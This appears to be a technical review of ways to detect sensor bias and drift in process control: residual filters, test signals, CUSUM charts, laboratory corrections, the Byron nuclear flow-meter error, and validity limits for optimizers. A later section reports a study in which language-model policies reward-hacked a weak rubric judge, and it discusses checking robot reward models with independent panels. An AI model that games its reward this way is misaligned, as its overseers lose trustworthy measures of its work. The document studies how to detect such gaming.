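*Direct identification of fault estimation filter for sensor faults* (Wan, Keviczky and Verhaegen, 2015) presents a way to estimate the size of a sensor fault without first building a full model of the plant. The method uses fault-free records to learn how past actions and readings predict the next reading. It then works backwards from the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted readings, to the fault that would have caused it. Working backwards can make small errors grow without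 limit, especially if the plant is unstable. The method prevents this by feeding back the part of the residual that the estimated fault does not explain, which is possible only if the fault's effect on the sensors meets certain mathematical conditions. The method was demonstrated on a simulated unstable aircraft.

The method makes no assumption about how a fault changes over time, so in principle it covers drift. It does assume that disturbances are random and average zero. A lasting change in a plant's feed would break that assumption, and the filter could report the change as a sensor fault. The method also needs fault-free records. If a sensor was already biased during the recording, the method would treat its error as normal behaviour.

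Mistaking a disturbance for a sensor bias is especially harmful when software corrects the readings automatically. In the first example, suppose the sensor is accurate, but the software attributes the disturbance of −0.3 to it and adds 0.3 to every reading. The controller then lowers the true value until the corrected reading is back at zero, so the correction introduces a bias that leaves the process 0.3 below target.

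### Signals that feedback does not alter

Another approach is to remove the controller's influence from the data before looking for faults. McNabb and Qin (2005) do this in *Fault Diagnosis in the Feedback-Invariant Subspace of Closed-Loop Systems* without a model of the process or the controller. Their method requires only that the process or controller have at least one time delay, which is usually true.

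A control action affects the readings only after a delay, so each reading has two parts. One part, which includes the effects of past control actions, is predictable from earlier readings. The other comes from shocks too recent for the controller to have counteracted. A least-squares regression on earlier readings (an orthogonal projection) removes the predictable part and leaves the effect of the recent shocks.

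Sun and Qin's simulated process has a delay of one sample and receives a random shock of variance 1 at every step. The readings have a variance of 1.64 under one controller and 1 under the best possible controller. The newest shock is the same in both cases, so a signal made only of new shocks does not depend on the controller.

The projection also removes the correlation between successive readings. Engineers can then apply principal component analysis, a standard method that models how measurements normally vary together and flags departures from that pattern. McNabb and Qin illustrated the procedure with one simulated example, which is weak evidence of how well it would work in a plant.

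Slow drift is hard to detect with this method too. A sudden bias of −0.3 appears in full in the first projected sample, before the controller can respond, but a drift of 0.001 per sample adds only about 0.001 to each. In a single-measurement loop, once the controller has returned the reading to its setpoint, past and present readings are both normal, so the projected signal looks normal even though the bias remains.

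### Deliberate test signals

Engineers can check for a fault by adding a test signal to the control action and measuring the response, instead of waiting for the fault to become apparent. Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, compared this approach with passive monitoring for detecting a loss of stiffness in a simulated chain of six masses joined by springs. They used fault-free runs to set each alarm threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, and limited the power of the test signal.

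When three known springs each lost 0.5% of their stiffness early in a 16-second run, passive monitoring detected the fault in 62% of runs. Adding the best test signal raised detection to 100% and halved the average delay, from 6.4 to 3.2 seconds. When the fault began later, the test signal raised detection from 36% to 99%. Passive monitoring also detected every fault when the springs lost 5% of their stiffness, so the test signal mainly helped with small faults.

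The task was harder when any one of the springs might be damaged and the frequencies of the ordinary load kept changing. A test signal raised the detection rate from 15% to 68% for an early 0.5% fault, and from 10% to 37% for a late fault. The best method recalculated its signal at every step. A signal calculated in advance stopped matching the load as the load changed. In the runs where the springs were known, it took 6.7 seconds to reveal an early fault, compared with 3.9 seconds for the recalculated signal.

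Robots can use their own movements to test for perception faults. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025), every method identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only a method that chose movements to expose faults identified the mild ones. Random movements worked less well.

Neither experiment involved a slowly drifting sensor, and the spring results do not apply to a constant bias. A weaker spring changes how the masses respond to a push, so engineers can detect it by pushing them. But if they add *w* to the action in *m = Gu + d + b*, the reading changes by *Gw* whatever the bias *b*. A sensor that reads a fixed percentage high would change the response, but so would a change in *G*.

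A test signal can still reveal a constant bias indirectly if the process responds differently at different operating points. Suppose the true value rises by 0.5 per unit of action when the process is on target, but by 0.44 per unit when the true value is 0.3 too high. Engineers suspend the feedback and raise the action by 0.2. The reading should rise by about 0.1 if the process is on target and by 0.088 if a bias has pushed it 0.3 too high. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, engineers need more than 300 readings at each setting for the difference between these two rises to reach three standard errors. The plant would run without feedback throughout the test and spend half of it deliberately away from its usual setting.

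*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) notes that research on test signals often neglects their effect on control performance. It proposes a controller whose objective combines following the target with identifying faults quickly. Designers then have to decide how much control performance to give up for earlier detection.

Experiments on a plant can be worthwhile for other reasons. In *Sensor Fault Detection and Process Monitoring in Water Resource Recovery Facilities*, a thesis on wastewater treatment, Samuelsson reports that experiments revealed many previously unknown disturbances in the sensors and the treatment process.

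### Controllers designed to make faults visible

Designers can also change the controller so that different faults leave different patterns. *Data-based fault detection and isolation using feedback control* (Ohran, Liu and colleagues, 2009) starts from the problem that almost any fault in a chemical reactor disturbs every measurement, because the reactor's variables usually all affect one another. For example, a change in concentration alters the temperature, which alters the reaction and so the concentration again.

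Their remedy is a controller that cancels some of these connections. For example, it might adjust the heating to cancel the effect of concentration on temperature. A change in the incoming concentration then disturbs the concentrations but not the temperature, whereas a heating fault disturbs both. Monitoring software checks which groups of measurements have stayed outside their normal limits for long enough, and compares the pattern with the one expected from each fault.

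The method cannot distinguish between two faults that produce the same pattern. Ohran and colleagues give the example of a change in inlet temperature and a failed heating jacket, which both act on the reactor's temperature. The method was also designed for disturbances and for faults in actuators, the devices that carry out control actions, not for biased sensors. A biased thermometer would add its error to the calculation that is supposed to keep the patterns separate.

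A companion conference paper, *Data-based Fault Detection and Isolation Using Output Feedback Control*, covers reactors where software must estimate some concentrations because no sensor measures them. A fault can corrupt those estimates and make the patterns harder to tell apart. The proposed estimator therefore uses only equations that the expected faults do not enter directly and takes measured values for everything else, so it also depends on accurate sensors. Both papers report tests on a simulated reactor.

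Retuning the existing controller is a smaller change. Sun and Qin simulated a fault that shifted the controlled quantity, and retuned the controller to make that quantity vary as little as possible. The share of faulty samples that set off the alarm rose from 94.3% to 97.7%. By their equations, the variance of the control action also rose, by 64%, which makes faults that show up in the control action harder to detect.

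They also simulated a distillation column with two controlled compositions. Retuning reduced variation in the direction of the fault but increased it in the other direction, so better detection would make the product less consistent. They warn that engineers could keep sacrificing performance this way and still never detect every faulty sample, because the time delay limits how far any controller can reduce variation.

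The calculation assumes that the controller does not change the size of the fault. With integral action and a biased sensor, this assumption is false, so reducing the variation in the reading would not help.

### Delays and false alarms with slow drift

A detection delay means little without an error rate, since an alarm that sounds constantly has no delay. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) measures the delay from the start of the fault to the alarm. An alarm is false if the sensor is healthy or its fault has not yet begun, and a missed alarm is a faulty sensor that never triggers one. The paper compares methods by their delays and false alarms at a fixed rate of missed alarms.

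Monitors can detect smaller errors by combining residuals over time. A survey, *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), reports that this suits gradual faults better than judging each reading separately. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the alarm sounds at three standard deviations, a bias of 0.1 sets off the alarm on 2.3% of single readings. It sets off the alarm on 97.7% of averages of 25 independent readings, because averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.02. Averaging does not remove model errors or lasting disturbances, which limit how small a drift the monitor can detect.

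Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, tested a residual-based monitor on a simulated farm of seven floating wind turbines. They injected nine faults, each lasting less than a minute. The monitor had a false alarm rate of about 0.08%. It caught all four actuator faults within 6.3 seconds but only two of the five sensor faults. The three it missed were sensors that read 5% or 10% high. A more specialised detector in earlier work had caught one of these, a blade-angle sensor fault, about 12 seconds after it began.

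The monitor caught two sensor faults, including a drifting blade-angle sensor that it reportedly detected after 0.1 seconds. That delay is hard to believe because, at the stated rate of 0.00004 degrees per second, the sensor would have drifted by only 0.000004 degrees when the alarm sounded and by less than 0.002 degrees over the whole episode. Either the rate is wrong or something else set off the alarm, so the result is poor evidence that residuals detect slow drift quickly.

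Martín Gómez and colleagues added an allowance for behaviour their model left out, and used the highest threshold that any of the seven turbines needed. These choices kept false alarms low but partly explain the missed faults. The allowance also made two different methods of calculating residuals give very similar alarm signals. Even a false alarm rate of 0.08% matters for slow faults. A plant monitor that ran one independent check a minute at that rate would raise about one false alarm a day, or roughly 100 before it caught a drift that took three months to matter.

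*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) reports a more useful result for drift. As a bias slowly grew in a drone's inertial sensors, the drone at first followed its path accurately and the ordinary residuals stayed within normal limits. But a measure of the control loop's stability rose steadily and gave a warning an average of 6.8 seconds before the flight became visibly unstable. The median position error at that point was still below 0.12 metres. The 6.8 seconds is counted back from visible instability, so it does not show how long the drift had gone undetected. The result is also less relevant to a chemical plant, where a drifting sensor can spoil the product for months without making the loop unstable.

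Some drifts may not need quick detection. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (2026), Saad Saoud simulated a ventilation controller that relied on carbon dioxide sensors and compared it with one that received the true concentrations. Ordinary sensor errors changed 2.59% of the controller's decisions, and eight times the normal drift changed 7.00%, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. Sensor errors could do little harm in this simulation, because even perfect readings only cut the share of time above the carbon dioxide limit from 48.2% to 41.3%.

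Smoothing the readings did not help there. Using the median of the last three readings raised the share of changed decisions from 2.59% to 6.31% under ordinary conditions. A separate monitor can use long averages without this problem because the controller still acts on the latest reading.

The direction of a drift can matter as much as its size. Samuelsson found in simulations that biased sensors could seriously reduce treatment efficiency, and that the direction of the bias appeared to be vital. A plant where drift in one direction does more harm could set a lower alarm threshold for that direction and accept more false alarms.

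### How retraining can hide a failing machine

Learning systems can conceal deterioration in a similar way, over weeks instead of minutes. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that retraining a robot after every deviation may teach it to compensate for a deteriorating machine. The monograph bases this warning on engineering reasoning and gives no experiment to show how often it happens.

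Suppose a gripper loses 1% of its remaining strength each week, and an alarm sounds when its grip is more than 5% too weak. With a fixed policy, the alarm sounds in week 6. If engineers retrain the policy every week, it learns to command slightly more force each time, and the grip is never much more than 1% too weak until the motor reaches its limit. The motor can deliver at most 25% more than the original command, so from week 23 the policy can't fully compensate for the lost strength. The alarm sounds in week 28, when the gripper has lost about a quarter of its strength.

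Now suppose the gripper works normally but its force sensor reads 1% lower each week. If training uses the sensor's readings, the policy learns the same increases in command. After 22 weeks the robot grips almost 25% too hard, while the readings still show a normal grip. As in the control loop, the record of commands shows that something has changed, but not whether it was the machine or the sensor. Retraining maintains the true grip in the first case, until the motor reaches its limit, but makes it steadily tighter in the second.

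Training a policy to tolerate errors can also remove the symptoms that would reveal them. Shehata's humanoid robot learned to keep dancing despite drift in its position estimate, so people could no longer tell from a fall that the estimate was getting worse.

*Physical AI* recommends finding the cause before choosing the remedy. A loose camera mount calls for repair and recalibration, whereas repeated failures on a new shape of bottle cap may justify more training. To help identify the cause, the robot should record what it observed, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software versions, any human intervention and the verified result. Engineers could also keep the original policy and compare its commands with the latest version's. In the gripper example, this would show a difference of more than 5% by week 5, although each weekly change was only about 1%.

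Fault detectors need the same precaution. If engineers refit a detector's model of normal behaviour every week to the previous week's data, the detector compares the gripper only with its condition a week earlier and finds a 1% change each time. With a model fitted once, when the machine was new, the detector would show the whole loss. But it would raise alarms for legitimate changes too, such as a new tool or a different product, so engineers would have to decide each time whether to repair the machine or update the model.

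## How well do independent measurements catch the error?

Engineers often cannot tell a biased sensor from a disturbance using only the control loop's own records, so plants also check their soft sensors against outside measurements, most often laboratory samples. Laboratory results arrive late and contain their own errors, so engineers have to decide how far to trust each one.

### Correcting a soft sensor from laboratory samples

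Let *d* be the laboratory result minus the uncorrected estimate for the same moment, and let *c* be the correction that the software adds to the estimate. The common rule moves *c* a fraction *K* of the way to each new difference:

c(new) = c + K(d − c)

Greg McMillan recommends a fraction *K* below 0.4 in Control Global's *Top of the plant bottom line*, which fits King's typical value of 0.35. A small *K* limits the damage from one bad result but slows the correction. At 0.35, one sample removes 35% of a sudden bias and three samples remove 73%. If the bias keeps growing by *r* between samples, the error just before each new result settles at *r/K*, which is almost three samples' worth of drift at *K* = 0.35.

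Each correction also copies random error into the estimate. King's factor for the added variance, 1 + K², is 1.12 at K = 0.35. It counts only the latest result, but earlier results remain in the correction with shrinking weights: *K* for the latest, K(1 − K) for the one before, K(1 − K)² for the one before that. If the random errors in the differences are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the correction is

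K²σ²[1 + (1 − K)² + (1 − K)⁴ + …] = Kσ²/(2 − K)

The next comparison with the laboratory adds a new random error of variance σ², so the total variance is 2σ²/(2 − K). The factor for repeated updates is therefore 2/(2 − K), or 1.21 at K = 0.35. King's version includes only the first term of the series. The two formulas agree at K = 1, where each result replaces the whole correction and the variance doubles.

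Both factors apply to the difference between the soft sensor and the laboratory result, which includes the laboratory's own random error. The soft sensor's true error can grow by a larger factor. If the soft sensor and the laboratory have equal random errors, repeated updates at K = 0.35 raise the variance of the true error by 42%, because the correction includes random error from both.

Some of that scatter is avoidable. King recommends a switch on the sampling point that logs the time when someone takes a sample, which is common practice in pharmaceutical plants. McMillan screens out infeasible analyser results. Screening guards against mislabelled samples, but if engineers judge feasibility by the soft sensor's own estimate, they could reject the results that show it failing.

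An on-stream analyser gives more frequent corrections, but it responds more slowly than the soft sensor, so the two disagree during any disturbance. King proposes delaying the soft sensor's reading to match the analyser's lag before comparing them.

### Adding up the differences

King's alternative is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a running total of the differences between the laboratory and soft sensor measurements. The slope of this total is the bias.

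Suppose the differences have a random scatter of 0.2 percentage points, and the soft sensor starts reading 0.2 points low after the fourth sample.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Running total | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
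| Alarm total | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The running total returns to zero after four samples and then climbs by about 0.22 per sample. Judging a slope by eye can mislead, however, because a running total of random errors with no bias also moves away from zero, typically by 0.9 points after 20 samples.

In King's example, the correction is the slope of a straight line fitted to the last six records of the running total. This slope is a weighted average of the last five differences, and its variance is 0.211σ². The traditional rule, which King wants to replace, has almost the same variance at K = 0.35 (0.212σ²). Applying the slope after every sample would therefore add about as much random error as the traditional rule. The method does better when engineers wait for a clear slope, because they then make few needless corrections to a soft sensor that is working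 properly.

An alarm needs a definition of "clear". The standard version subtracts an allowance *k* from each difference and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

C(new) = max(0, C + d − k)

The alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) sets *k* to half the shift that engineers want to detect, which gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms. In the example *k* is 0.1, and the last row of the table shows the result. With a threshold of 0.3 the alarm sounds at sample 7, three samples after the bias began, and with a threshold of 0.6 it sounds at sample 10.

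The lower threshold looks better in this series only because the series is too short to contain a false alarm. Engineers compare thresholds by the average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of samples before an alarm. A standard approximation gives the following values for a CUSUM that detects bias in one direction. The last row is for a simpler rule that tests each difference separately.

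| Alarm rule | Samples to detect a bias of 0.2 | Samples between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM above 0.3 | 3.5 | 21 |
| CUSUM above 0.6 | 6.4 | 120 |
| CUSUM above 1.0 | 10 | 940 |
| One difference above 0.6 | 44 | 740 |

With daily samples, the lowest threshold would raise a false alarm about every three weeks. The highest would raise one about every two and a half years and still detect the bias in ten days, compared with six weeks for the simpler rule. Slow drift takes longer to detect. If the bias grew by 0.01 points a day, the highest threshold would trigger an alarm after about 24 days, ignoring random error, when the bias had reached 0.24 points.

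If software already corrects the estimate after each sample, engineers should chart the uncorrected differences, since the corrected ones stay small while the sensor deteriorates. They also need to check the laboratory instrument, because one that reads 0.2 points high produces the same slope as a soft sensor that reads 0.2 points low. Adjusting the soft sensor to match that instrument would give the controller a bias it did not have before. More samples would make the slope clearer, but engineers still could not tell from it which measurement was wrong.

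### Shared errors at Byron

At the Byron nuclear station, engineers checked the ultrasonic flow meters many times before they discovered the error. Jury reported that they recalculated Unit 1's correction factor five times in a year, and found no differences when they tested with different computers, electronics and software versions. But every check used the same method on the same pipes, so none could reveal an error that came from either.

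The comparison that finally prompted concern, in August 2003, used an additional ultrasonic meter on the common header. Its reading differed by about 1.6% from the sum of the four branch meters. According to Exelon's *Byron Station Thermal Power Measurement* (2003), a presentation given that September, engineers had found signal noise on some of the branch meters but none on the header meter. They took the header reading as correct and estimated that the two reactors had reached at most 101.6% and 100.4% of their licensed power. Exelon also planned to install header meters at Byron and Braidwood that autumn as another way to calculate the correction. A review in spring 2002 had included a similar comparison and concluded that the meters were working as designed.

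A radioactive tracer test in 2004 then showed that the header meter was biased too. In a typical test of this kind, engineers inject a tracer at a known rate *q* and concentration C₁, let it mix, and measure its concentration C₂ downstream. The flow is then approximately

F = qC₁/C₂

Errors in a tracer measurement can come from the injection rate, incomplete mixing or the concentration measurements. Pressure pulses in the pipe and deposits in a venturi don't directly affect the calculation. Kuczynski reported that the tracer results validated the venturis and showed that the header meter was reading low. Exelon therefore raised its worst-case figures by 1.0 percentage point for Unit 1 and 1.5 percentage points for Unit 2.

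Comparing two meters reveals only the difference between their errors, b₁ − b₂, so any error they share cancels. Suppose the true flow at Unit 1 was 100. Based on the average correction after 2001, the venturis would have read about 100, the header meter about 99.1 and the branch meters about 97.6. Comparing the header and branch meters therefore revealed roughly two-thirds of the branch meters' error. Anyone who trusted the header meter would have concluded that the venturis read almost 1% high, which was believable because deposits often make venturis read high.

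The comparison did worse at Braidwood Unit 1, where it missed almost all of the error. NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) explains that the unit's header and branch meters agreed closely in May 2003, so Exelon left them in service that August. Exelon later withdrew them as well, and an inspection report put the unit's highest power at 101.07% of its licensed limit.

The header meter's clean signal was also misleading. Exelon had blamed noise for corrupting the branch readings, but the header meter was biased without any detectable noise, so Kuczynski called that explanation incomplete. Passing a test for one known fault, such as noise, is weak evidence that an instrument is accurate.

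Whether a reference is independent depends on the error in question. An ultrasonic meter is a good check on a venturi that may have deposits in it, but not on another ultrasonic meter of the same design.

### Scoring robots with reward models they did not train on

Wan and colleagues describe a close equivalent of laboratory correction for robots. Their method, SureSim, pairs a few physical trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated results by the average difference between the two. They argue that researchers would need to recalculate the shift after retraining the policy, because the new policy behaves differently.

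For learned reward models, they propose a panel of models that the policy never trained against. At each checkpoint, a saved version of the policy, researchers would take the attempts that the training reward model accepted and report what share of them the panel rejects. They would also score the first and last checkpoints with both, and calculate

(panel's gain) / (training model's gain)

A ratio of one would mean that the panel confirms the whole improvement, and a ratio of zero would mean that it confirms none of it. Wan and colleagues say the necessary simulators and training code are available, but that nobody has yet made this measurement in robotics.

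The evidence that independent measurements can catch the error comes from language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. A second model, the judge, supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, called a rubric. Every 25 training iterations, a panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the same answers against the same rubrics. With a weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria in medicine at the start of training and 65% at the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

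An outside medical benchmark supported the panel's verdict. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest on it at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the weak judge's scores kept rising.

The panel used the same rubrics as the judge, so, like the header meter at Byron, it could not detect an error it shared with the measurement it was checking. Even with the stronger judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained model, while models that graded without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a smaller version of the test, which uses one stronger judge from another family every 20 steps, and cautions that this judge is "not ground truth" either.

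Robot reward models also share errors. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", Robometer and RoboReward both still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher. RoboReward gave those attempts 4.91 out of 5, against 4.83. It would therefore be a poor check on a policy trained with Robometer.

The proposed ratio would not expose the problem. In the main drawer experiment, the starting policy's successes averaged 0.64 with Robometer and 0.95 with RoboReward. Its wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61 and 0.95, and the published averages imply about 0.18 and 0.72 for its other failures. Suppose training on Robometer changes the outcome of some of these other failures, and the average score for each outcome stays the same. Each failure that becomes a success raises the Robometer score by 0.46 and the RoboReward score by 0.23, a ratio of 0.5. Each failure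 that becomes a wrong-drawer attempt raises them by 0.43 and 0.23, so the ratio is still about 0.5. The ratio is well below one even when the improvement is entirely real, because the average RoboReward scores for these failures and for successes are closer together than the Robometer ones.

Luo and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes independently of the reward. A simulator can record which drawer moved, as could a position sensor on each drawer when the robot is physical. People can also label videos. If wrong-drawer failures rose from 14% to 25%, as they did with Robometer, 120 labelled attempts from each policy would give a difference of just over two standard errors. With 512 attempts from each, the difference would be about 4.5 standard errors.

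### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it catches | How often | Delay | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory correction by a fraction *K* | Lasting bias | Each sample, perhaps daily | Several samples | Sampling and analysis | Bias in the laboratory |
| CUSUM of the same samples | Small biases and drift | Each sample | About 3 to 10 samples in the example | Almost nothing extra | Bias in the laboratory |
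| Second meter of the same type | Faults in only one meter | Continuously, once installed | Short | Another meter | Faults common to the design |
| Tracer test | Errors in either type of flow meter | Rarely | Until someone orders a test | Specialist work | Changes after the test |
| Panel of other reward models | Errors specific to the training model | Each checkpoint | Up to one checkpoint | Extra model runs | Errors common to the models or the rubric |
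| Human labels or measured outcomes | Any failure that engineers have defined | Selected checkpoints | Time to label or measure | Staff time or extra sensors | Failures nobody defined or recorded |

Frequent checks tend to have more in common with the measurement they are checking, while more independent ones tend to be slow or expensive. Byron had used its ultrasonic corrections for most of the time since May 2000 before a tracer test in 2004 settled which meter was right. A plant could combine the two kinds of check, using a tracer test to find out which meter is right and a cheaper comparison to watch for later changes. A robotics team might likewise have people label attempts only occasionally and more often run a panel like Mahmoud and colleagues', which needed three model calls per criterion at each checkpoint.

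### Taking references at new operating points

An independent reference can still miss an error if engineers use it only where the plant usually runs. In the earlier example of a soft sensor with the wrong slope, years of laboratory samples at the usual impurity of 2.0% would not have revealed the 0.25-point error at 2.5%. Collecting data only at steady state can narrow the range further, and King notes that it might miss times when the process is away from target.

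Taking samples at each new operating point works well in this example if the optimizer waits for the results. With K = 0.35, the error falls from 0.25 points to 0.12 after one sample and 0.03 after three, because the controller also lowers the temperature as the correction grows. But an optimizer that chose a new setpoint every hour would make 24 choices between daily samples, and each result would apply to conditions the plant had already left.

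Correcting the estimate at the new point also makes it wrong at the old one. If the optimizer later returned the setpoint to 2.0%, the full correction for 2.5% would leave the true impurity at 1.75%. Engineers can avoid this by using samples from both points to correct the slope, but this takes many more samples. The slope is wrong by 0.05 points per degree, and the two points are 5 degrees apart. If each difference has a random scatter of 0.2 points, one sample at each temperature estimates the slope error with a standard error of 0.057. Twenty samples at each would reduce it to 0.013.

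Recalibrating at a new operating point also requires a reference that is independent at that point. A bias that varies with power, as at Byron, is a good reason to recalibrate whenever power changes. But when Byron's staff recalculated the correction after the reactors' licensed power went up, they used the same meters, and the new correction made Unit 1's calculated power less accurate.

For robots, the equivalent is to check attempts by the trained policy as well as the original one. Wan and colleagues propose labelling attempts from the first and last checkpoints in the same way and reporting how much the reward model's error has grown. Luo and colleagues took 20,992 attempts by a second starting policy and the policies trained from it, and ranked them by Robometer's score. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of all the attempts but 41 of the 64 with the highest scores, which suggests checking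 the top attempts first. Labelling only those would exaggerate how common the failure was, but a person could do it in an afternoon and would see what the training was rewarding. A plant could similarly spend its extra laboratory samples on the setpoints with the highest predicted profit.

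## Does restricting the optimizer work better than monitoring it?

Laboratory samples and tracer tests reveal an error only after a controller has acted on it. Engineers can also limit in advance what a controller or optimizer may do. They might keep an optimizer close to the conditions in its model's data, make a controller respond less to doubtful estimates, or keep suspicious rewards out of an agent's training. These restrictions can prevent harm before anyone detects a fault, but they also block some useful changes.

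### Keeping an optimizer close to its data

A data-driven model's validity domain is the range of operating conditions where it has enough data for engineers to trust it. Engineers usually enforce this domain by setting a separate minimum and maximum for each input, but these limits allow combinations that the plant has never run. For example, if operators always raise steam and reflux together, the records will include high steam and low reflux, but never at the same time.

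Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, tested two tighter boundaries. One is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. In two dimensions, it is shaped like a rubber band stretched around the points. An optimizer can handle it easily because its edges are straight, but it includes any empty space between the points.

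The other boundary comes from a one-class classifier, which learns where the data are dense. It allows a setting *x* only if

Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ

Each term measures how close *x* is to a data point xᵢ. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ, while γ controls how quickly that measure falls with distance. The boundary can bend inwards, go around holes and leave out stray points.

Schweidtmann and colleagues fitted neural networks to eight artificial data sets and searched for the setting with the lowest predicted value. In a banana-shaped data set, restricting the search to the convex hull still allowed the optimizer to choose a point in the empty hollow. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value was about 3.3, an error of 8.52. With the classifier, the error at the chosen setting was 0.11. The classifier gave a much smaller error than the hull in five of the eight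 data sets and about the same error in the other three.

The classifier did worse on a data set called Box2. It excluded a setting where the network predicted −4.2 with an error of only 0.05, so the optimizer reached only −3.8, about 0.4 worse. Avoiding the mistake in the banana data set improved the result by about 7.6, which would offset the losses even if there were only one data set like the banana for every 19 like Box2.

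The full method uses the classifier only if an analysis of the data finds holes or separate clusters, and otherwise uses the hull. A banana-shaped data set has neither, so the method would use the hull, which produced the largest error. Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis identifies only some of the cases where a hull is unsuitable.

They also applied the classifier to records from a sulfur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy, which removes sulfur compounds from refinery gas. Two neural networks estimated the hydrogen sulfide and sulfur dioxide in the outgoing gas, and the optimizer chose an air flow to bring them to a ratio of two to one. It found a setting where the predicted mismatch was almost zero, but this was a single calculation from one recorded operating point. They had no physical model of the plant and did not test the controller in closed loop, so the true ratio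 at that setting is unknown.

### Later tests of validity boundaries

*Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) compared these boundaries with several others on 210 artificial problems. The most successful was the isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen inputs. An unusual point is isolated after only a few splits, so the optimizer may choose only settings that take more splits to isolate. The table shows how much of the gap between the unrestricted result and the true optimum each boundary closed on average. The last two columns count the problems in which the boundary improved or worsened the true result.

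| Boundary | Gap closed | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 194 | 15 |
| One-class classifier | 62.1% | 172 | 38 |
| Distance to the nearest data point | 58.2% | 173 | 30 |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 146 | 36 |

These results probably overstate how well the boundaries work, because Shi and colleagues centred every data set on the true optimum. Some of the models were linear regressions that explained almost none of the variation in the test data. On one function, where a perfect result is 0, such a model led an unrestricted optimizer to an average of 3,941 and a restricted one to 47. A model that poor could not have guided the optimizer to a good setting, but the boundary kept it near the middle of the data, where the optimum was.

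A second test removed the data closest to the optimum, and the isolation forest again did best overall. But the remaining data still surrounded the optimum. A plant's records, by contrast, cluster around its usual operating point, and its owner buys an optimizer hoping to find a better point elsewhere.

Computing time may also matter for an optimizer that runs every hour. Shi and colleagues' solver took nearly the full 60 minutes it was allowed on each of ten problems that included a linear model of a four-input function and the classifier. Schweidtmann and colleagues' reformulation solved each of their eight two-input problems in less than a second.

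*Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) describes a softer option, which is to subtract a penalty for distance from the data from the objective. The optimizer can then leave the validity domain if the predicted gain exceeds the penalty, so a large enough prediction error would defeat this safeguard.

Two newer methods move the boundary during the search. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) defines a region around the current solution and shapes it to the spread of the data used to build the current model. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) requires the model to be valid only in the conditions that a design would reach during its manoeuvres. This avoids rejecting a good design over conditions it would never meet, and adds almost no computation.

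### Errors inside the boundary

None of these boundaries removes false optima in well-sampled regions, because they depend only on a setting's inputs and not on whether the model's prediction there is correct. In one set of Shi and colleagues' problems, the unrestricted optimizer already chose settings among the data, and its predictions were wrong by 0.76 on average. The classifier, the hull and the nearest-point rule all left the result and the error unchanged. Schweidtmann and colleagues' classifier also allowed a false optimum in a box-shaped data set with a hole. The network's error was 0.70 at the chosen setting, and the true result was roughly 0.4 worse than the best available inside the boundary.

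The vinyl acetate models had the same weakness, since the optimizer never left the range of their training data. Disagreement between models, one of the validity signals the aerodynamic study suggests, might not have revealed this weakness, because the 20 versions of each model agreed closely on the validation data.

Sensor drift can also make a boundary ineffective, because the software checks it against sensor readings instead of true values. Suppose a plant has data from operating between 80°C and 100°C, and its thermometer begins to read 3°C low. An optimizer restricted to 100°C could then run the plant at 103°C, outside the range of the data.

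### Lowering the gain in semiconductor plants

Some of a model's estimates can deserve less trust than others, even inside its validity domain. Semiconductor plants can account for this when they adjust the process between wafers. Measuring every wafer would slow production and require many more instruments, so they measure a few and estimate the rest with a soft sensor, which they call virtual metrology.

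Cheng, Kao and Wu (2014), in *Advanced process control system and method utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index*, a patent, apply this to a machine that polishes wafers. The expected amount removed is *Au + η*, where *A* is a standard removal rate, *u* is the polishing time and η is a correction. After each wafer, the controller compares the measured or estimated removal *m* with *Au* and updates the correction:

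η(new) = α(m − Au) + (1 − α)η

The fraction α, called the gain, works like *K* in the laboratory correction of a soft sensor. The gain is 0.35 when *m* is a measurement. When *m* is an estimate, the software can multiply the gain by a reliance index between 0 and 1.

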